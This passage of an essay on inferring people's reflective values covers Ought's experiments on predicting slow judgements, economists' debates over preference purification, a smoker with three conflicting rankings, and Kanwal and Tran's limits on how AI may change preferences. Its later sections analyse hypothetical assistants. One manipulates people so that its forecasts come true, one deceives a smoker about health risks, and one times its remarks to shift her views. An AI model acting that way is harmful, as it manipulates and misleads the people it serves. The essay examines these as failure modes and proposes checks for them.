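Both designs define an answer that nobody can compute exactly, so any practical version would have to predict it. The research organisation Ought worked on a modest form of this prediction with Owain Evans and others. In his slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans describes an agent that takes the action a person would most approve of after slow judgement, and links the idea to Christiano's work on reflection. Ought told volunteers using ThinkAgain, its data-collection web app, that the goal was to help build systems that predict people's preferences after deliberation.

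Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tested whether quick judgements, which are easy to collect, could help predict slow ones. They gathered about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people gave the probability that a comparison of quantities was true, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They had to answer within 15 seconds, then could revise their answer over the next minute and again over three more minutes. In the other, they judged whether politicians' statements were true, and could use a search engine and take up to eight minutes in total.

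The algorithms had to predict the final probability each person gave. The table shows their mean squared error, where lower is better:

| Prediction | Political statements | Comparing quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best algorithm, with all the slow judgements in the training data | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Best algorithm, with slow judgements for about 3% of cases | 0.127 | 0.112 |
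| Average judgement, given the correct answer | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| The correct answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |

With all the slow judgements, the best algorithm reduced the error by 10% on political statements and 29% on quantities, compared with always guessing 50%. With very few of them, it still reduced the error by 7% and 19%, which suggests that quick judgements carry useful information about slow ones. The last row shows that predicting someone's conclusion differs from finding the truth. A system that was given every correct answer, and assumed that people would reach it with certainty, did worse than always guessing 50%.

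When all the slow judgements were available, the best algorithm ignored who was answering and pooled everyone's judgements on a question. It therefore predicted what people in general would conclude, but the smoker needs a prediction about herself. Evans and colleagues explained that people's slow judgements differed less from their quick ones than the researchers had hoped, that the most accurate two-thirds of participants might all have been equally skilled, and that there were too few questions for the algorithms to learn from the questions' wording. A third task, in which researchers judged how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, came closer to a question about values, but it attracted too few volunteers.

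Ought planned to use such predictions to extend people's judgement. Its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, describes training a fast system to predict a person's judgements, letting people use the system to make better ones, and training a new system on those. Each round resembles one step from J to R[J] in Christiano's definition. In 2020, Ought wrote in *Judgmental forecasting today* that it needed machines that think as we would "if we knew more, were wiser, and had more time". It saw no compelling proposal for training them to help with hard qualitative questions, and doubted that imitation learning, the usual method for language models, would scale far enough.

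Language models now have the general knowledge that the 2018 algorithms lacked, and they can use what a person has said about herself. But the experiments by Park and colleagues and by Ellis and Huang both measured how well a model predicts the answers people give without being asked to deliberate first.

Blair and colleagues' system came closer to the target because it predicted judgements that people made after a reflective conversation, but its input included that conversation. To spare the smoker a month of reflection, an AI would have to predict her verdict from what she had said beforehand.

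Researchers could test this by recording people's first answers on decisions such as whether to have children, having a model predict their views a month later, and comparing the predictions with what they then say. As with Blair and colleagues' system, the test would need several groups given different material, since a model might only be good at predicting the effect of one reading list. In *Falsifiability of theories of deliberated preferences* (2023), Olivier Cailloux addresses whether evidence could refute a theory of what people prefer after deliberation. A prediction about people's views in a month can be checked directly. For a verdict that would take centuries of reflection, the best available evidence might be that a model had predicted the results of a week's reflection from a day's, and of a year's from a month's. We would still learn little from this about changes that only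 begin after decades.

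## Whether there is one answer to infer

A prediction of the smoker's reflective values can be right only if reflection would lead her to definite values. Most methods for inferring values assume that people have settled values despite their mistakes, and that a good enough model of those mistakes would reveal them. Economists have argued for years about whether this is true.

### The inner rational agent

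Economists who advise governments on what is good for people often "purify" people's preferences first. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain the shell's errors, but nobody has explained how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be complete and consistent.

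One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it back, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, so the difference looks irrational. But we can't tell from the difference whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

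Their main argument concerns Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner, who is Joe without any limits on attention, information, reasoning or self-control. He knows how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, and he knows that a food's position is no reason to prefer it. But no theory of rational choice guarantees that these facts determine which food he prefers. If they don't, he can follow his inclination towards whatever is at the front without making any error. Removing all of Joe's errors would then leave his choices as dependent on the food's position as before.

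If a truly rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner might have to make up a ranking, and it would be a stretch to say that Joe had held it all along. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as when several companies sell identical electricity on complicated tariffs and a customer pays more than necessary. They have doubts about choices whose options can't be ranked objectively in this way, and smoking seems to be one.

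The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what Joe prefers without imagining an agent inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he prefers fruit. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer by extending the story. Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria, hungry and looking at the cake, he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. He cares about health, small pleasures, resolve and spontaneity in both places, but weighs them differently. We could ask him which weighting is really his, but his answer might also depend on where we ask.

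This story shows that people can regret either choice, but not that they usually do. If Joe favoured fruit at home, at work and on holiday, and favoured cake only when he was hungry and could see it, many people would accept Hausman's verdict, assuming that a view held in more situations has more authority.

Another reply defines Joe's purified preferences as those of the most similar possible person whose attitudes are all consistent with one another, so it needs no inner agent or hidden reasoning in Joe's head. But two such people may be equally similar to Joe. For example, someone who makes Allais-type choices can become consistent by changing either of the two choices.

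### Mistakes without true preferences

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, the economist Bernheim (2016) gives up the idea of true preferences but keeps the idea of a mistake. He thinks people probably weigh the many sides of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights depend on what stands out at the time. If so, there is no stored ranking to compare a choice with. He therefore calls a choice mistaken if the person had the relevant information but misunderstood the options, and would choose differently if they understood them.

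In Bernheim's example, Norma picks a yellow box of pears because she misremembers it as containing bananas. If she would have picked a red box of apples after looking inside both, she made a mistake. But if she opens the yellow box and says only that she wishes she had picked the apples, we can't tell whether she misremembered or changed her mind. Bernheim rejects regret as a test of error because it arbitrarily favours the later view over the earlier one, as Armstrong's regret assumption does.

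After setting the mistakes aside, Bernheim leaves any remaining conflicts unresolved. He counts x as unambiguously better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose one person gave both mug valuations and understood the situation each time. The mug would then be worth at least $3.12 and at most $7.12 to her. She would gain by buying it for $2 and lose by buying it for $8, but at $5 the effect on her welfare would be ambiguous. Asking her which situation she would rather decide in wouldn't settle the matter, because that would be another choice in another situation.

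This approach can go further for addiction than for mugs. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel argued in 2004 that addictive substances disrupt a brain mechanism that learns which cues predict rewards, making it exaggerate the connection. If the smoker lights up because she has seen her lighter, she may be misjudging what the cigarette will do for her. Even if such choices are excluded, the ones she makes away from any cue may conflict with each other.

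Thoma (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can withstand the criticism if economists rethink its foundations. Sugden has defended the claim that most of the field relies on an inner rational agent, and Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) replies to him.

### Different routes, different conclusions

Reflection may not resolve the conflicts that Bernheim leaves open. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that a person can reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she hears arguments, the company she keeps and the mood she starts in. If the smoker starts reflecting after a frightening cough, she may read about lung disease first and then dismiss her friends' reasons for smoking as excuses. If she starts on a happy Friday evening, she may later dismiss the medical advice as nagging. She need not believe anything false or reason badly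 in either case, so an error model gives no grounds for choosing between the two conclusions.

Defenders of reflection can reply that she stopped too soon, and that the differences might disappear once she had heard everything on both routes. The Osnabrück experiment on the Allais choices doesn't test this, because each subject read only one side's argument. Other defenders accept that the conclusions may differ. Yudkowsky's rule of acting only on the coherent parts gives an AI little to act on if the conclusions have little in common. Ku's weighting usually produces an answer, but that answer depends on which criteria the program attributes to the smoker.

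### An agent with three rankings

The LessWrong user orthonormal (2017), in *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models*, suggested testing inference methods on an agent that has three rankings of outcomes instead of one. If one option beats the others on at least two of the rankings, the agent takes it. Otherwise it picks at random from all the available options.

Suppose the smoker is like this and ranks three plans by health, friendship and calm:

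| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Stop | Fridays only | Every evening |
| Friendship | Fridays only | Every evening | Stop |
| Calm | Every evening | Stop | Fridays only |

Smoking only on Fridays is best for friendship because her non-smoking friends don't mind it, and worst for calm because it makes the craving last all week.

She chooses stopping over Fridays only because it is better for her health and calm. She chooses Fridays only over every evening for her health and friendships, and every evening over stopping for her friendships and calm. Her choices go in a circle, and if she is offered all three plans, she picks one at random.

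No utility function fits these choices, even though each choice between two plans is perfectly predictable. If an observer sees each pair equally often, the best-fitting softmax model assigns all three plans the same value and gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen. The observer would conclude that she doesn't care how much she smokes, although she has three definite and conflicting views about it.

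The order in which she considers the plans can determine which one she chooses, even if her values stay the same. If she compares two plans and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so a friend who wanted her to stop could ensure that by mentioning stopping last.

Suppose she notices the circle and reflects until she has resolved it. She might decide that one of the rankings was never really hers, perhaps because the health worries were her mother's, her friends had pressured her, or the calm was only relief from craving. She then scores each plan on the remaining rankings, with 2 points for the best, 1 for the middle and 0 for the worst.

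| Ranking she drops | Stop | Fridays only | Every evening | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Health | 1 | 2 | 3 | Every evening |
| Friendship | 3 | 1 | 2 | Stop |
| Calm | 2 | 3 | 1 | Fridays only |

Dropping any one of the rankings removes the circle, and with it her reason for reflecting. If she drops the first ranking that someone gives her reason to doubt, the result could depend on whom she talks to first. A conversation with her doctor about withdrawal could lead her to smoke only on Fridays, while one with a friend who traced her fear of illness back to her mother might lead her to smoke every evening. A standard of reflection that requires only consistency would accept either conclusion.

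The points system is an addition to the original model. If she instead required the two remaining rankings to agree, they would settle only one of the three comparisons, and which one would depend on the ranking she dropped. The example also depends on an exact balance between the rankings. If the Fridays-only plan were better for her calm than stopping, it would beat each of the other plans on two of the three rankings, and it would come first or tie for first whichever ranking she dropped. Reflection may therefore have a stable result for some people even if it does not for others.

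### What an inference method should report

Suppose there is a fourth plan, to smoke two packs a day alone at home, which comes last on all three rankings. According to orthonormal, a good inference method should not lead an AI to bring about an outcome when it could have brought about one that ranks higher on all three. The smoker herself doesn't meet this standard. When she is offered all four plans, none beats the others on two rankings, so she picks at random and chooses the fourth a quarter of the time.

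A method that reports a single ranking must either invent an order for the other three plans or rank them as equal, which would treat incomparable values as indifference.

A *partial order*, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked, fits better. It would put the two-pack plan below the other three and leave those three unranked against each other. That is enough for an assistant to know what to avoid when it can't ask her.

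A set of possible rankings holds more information than a partial order. It could include each conclusion in the table, along with the change of mind that leads to it. If she later decided that the calm was only relief from craving, the assistant would know that this pointed to Fridays only. The set is therefore the best thing to report. The assistant can work out the partial order from it by keeping only the comparisons that hold in every ranking.

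Bernheim's test would support fewer conclusions, because it relies on choices alone. The smoker sometimes picks the two packs when better plans are available, so no plan counts as unambiguously better than that one. Bernheim couldn't exclude this choice as a mistake, since she understands all four plans. Using only her choices between pairs would make the ranking circular again, with each of the three main plans unambiguously better than the next. Bernheim proves that his relation can't be circular, but the proof assumes that the data include a choice from every possible set of options.

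To do better, an observer would have to learn about the three rankings. That requires an assumption that goes beyond the person's choices, such as that she is telling the truth about her reasons.

### Values that are not preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object to describing the smoker's concerns only as rankings. They call preference a *thin* concept because a preference ranks one option above another without including the reason. *Thick* concepts, such as health, humour and beauty, describe a thing as well as evaluate it. The difference matters when a person faces something new. We can't infer what the smoker would think of nicotine pouches from her ranking of three smoking plans, but we could make a good guess if we knew whether by "health" she meant her lungs or freedom from addiction.

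Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options using several evaluative concepts, weighs the evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides. In the smoker's case, the evaluations are orderly and only the weighing fails. The model can represent this failure by leaving some options unranked, by using a separate score for each value, or by giving a range instead of a single number. They doubt that decisions alone reveal enough about the concepts people use, and suggest drawing on what language models have learned about the meanings of evaluative words.

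A preference ordering also mixes values with everything else that affects choice. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that someone who puts career before relationships has the same preference ordering whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. Economists can try to correct preferences for bias or missing information, but they then have to decide what counts as full information, and they can't work that out from the preferences. Edelman and colleagues would instead restrict what can count as a value, so that an AI doesn't mistake an addiction for a value. That restriction is also a normative assumption, and it would decide much of the smoker's case before anyone asked her.

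Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, try to explain behaviour without starting from preferences. They model a person's mind as something like a language model trained on her culture. She acts by completing a pattern, in effect asking what someone like her does in a situation like this. A smoker outside with her friends does what smokers do, and at the clinic she does what sensible patients do and says that she wants to quit. On this theory, her tastes develop through experience, company and culture. Rationality is itself a norm, and what counts as good reasoning varies between communities. A standard of reflection would then also be something she had learned from the people around her.

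Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory can explain everything reward-based theories can, and more simply. But if both kinds of theory fit the same behaviour, observing the smoker won't show which is right, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs give reason to distrust simplicity as a guide to what someone values. Even if Leibo and colleagues' theory is correct, learning how she came to care about her health would not show that she doesn't care about it.

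Constructed preferences can also be fairly stable. Bernheim notes that a person may reach roughly consistent conclusions because she weighs things in a similar way each time. An AI could then try to learn how she does this in different situations, instead of looking for a stored ranking. It could be fairly confident where her conclusions agree across situations. Where they differ, someone would have to decide which situations should count.

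### Forecasts that come true because she reads them

If people form their values in context, an AI that predicts those values becomes part of the context. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to like an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. This happens most when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, which is also when they might most want a forecast.

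Suppose the smoker, left to herself, has a 50% chance of deciding to stop. If an AI tells her that on reflection she would stop, the chance rises to 70%. If it tells her that she would keep smoking, the chance falls to 30%. Either forecast then has a 70% chance of being right, compared with 50% for a forecast she never saw. An AI trained for accuracy could therefore learn to show people its forecasts and make them persuasive. Its developers could check for this by hiding a random half of the forecasts from the people they are about and comparing how often each half came true. The check would not reveal influence from other things the AI did, such as choosing what people read.

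Micah Carroll and colleagues have studied this problem by treating preferences as something an AI's actions can change. As Kanwal and Tran describe their work, common training methods favour a person's preferences from different times. Learning from demonstrations favours what she wanted at the start, learning from her ratings favours what she thinks after the interaction, and a recommender system typically favours what she wants in the moment.

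Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule, under which an AI may take an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran expect that an AI following this rule would do nothing in many real cases. For instance, it could not help the smoker to stop if one of her possible future selves would rather have kept smoking.

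### Judging the change afterwards

Kanwal and Tran propose several limits on how an AI may change a person. One of them, *reflective endorsement*, depends on her judgement at the end:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is the whole course of events, including how her beliefs and preferences changed, and θ_T is her preferences at the final time T. D measures how strongly she would wish at time T that events had taken some other readily available course, and ε is the largest value of D allowed.

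Suppose ε is 0.2 and three AI assistants each spend four months with a copy of the smoker:

| What the assistant does | How she ends up | D | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives her accurate information about the risks | Has stopped and is mostly glad | 0.1 | Yes |
| Tells her that the risks are exaggerated | Smokes more and is delighted | 0 | Yes |
| Tells her bluntly about early damage to her lungs | Has stopped but wishes she had never been told | 0.4 | No |

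The assistant that deceives her scores best because it has changed the preferences by which she judges it. The blunt one fails, although she may have learned more from it than from either of the others. Endorsement after the fact is therefore not enough to distinguish growth from manipulation. The result also depends on T, since she might be grateful for the blunt warning a year later.

Kanwal and Tran also limit how far and how fast an AI may move someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have been. Suppose the smoker's wish to stop is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and would have stayed there. The accurate assistant raises it by 0.1 a month, and the deceptive one lowers it by the same amount. Over four months, the monthly gaps from 0.5 add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1 in both cases, so any limit that stops one assistant also stops the other.

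Another of their limits does distinguish the two. An AI must not act in ways that are expected to increase the factual errors affecting a person's preferences. If the smoker first believes her risk of lung disease is 10%, when it is really 15%, and the deceptive assistant lowers her estimate to 2%, her error grows from 5 percentage points to 13.

But an AI can manipulate someone without misleading her about the facts. Suppose a fourth assistant always brings up smoking on Friday evenings, when she is outside with her friends, and never on Sundays, after her daughter has called. Her beliefs remain accurate, her preferences change slowly, and she is happy with the result. She also feels less conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values, which satisfies another limit. Under the final limit, an AI must keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. This might restrain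 the assistant, but only if it recognised that it was unsure.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that deciding which changes are improvements requires further normative commitments. They also say that comparing a person with how she would have been without the AI is inadequate in cases such as addiction, where leaving her alone may do harm.

A better test would be to ask her about the method as well as the result. The developers could show her when the assistant had raised the subject, what it had left out, and how copies of her had ended up under a different schedule. She might still be glad of the accurate information but feel cheated by the Friday conversations. This test could also fail if the assistant had changed her opinion of such methods, so it would help to ask her beforehand which ones she would allow. But she might then refuse to hear about damage to her lungs, and later wish that someone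 had told her anyway.
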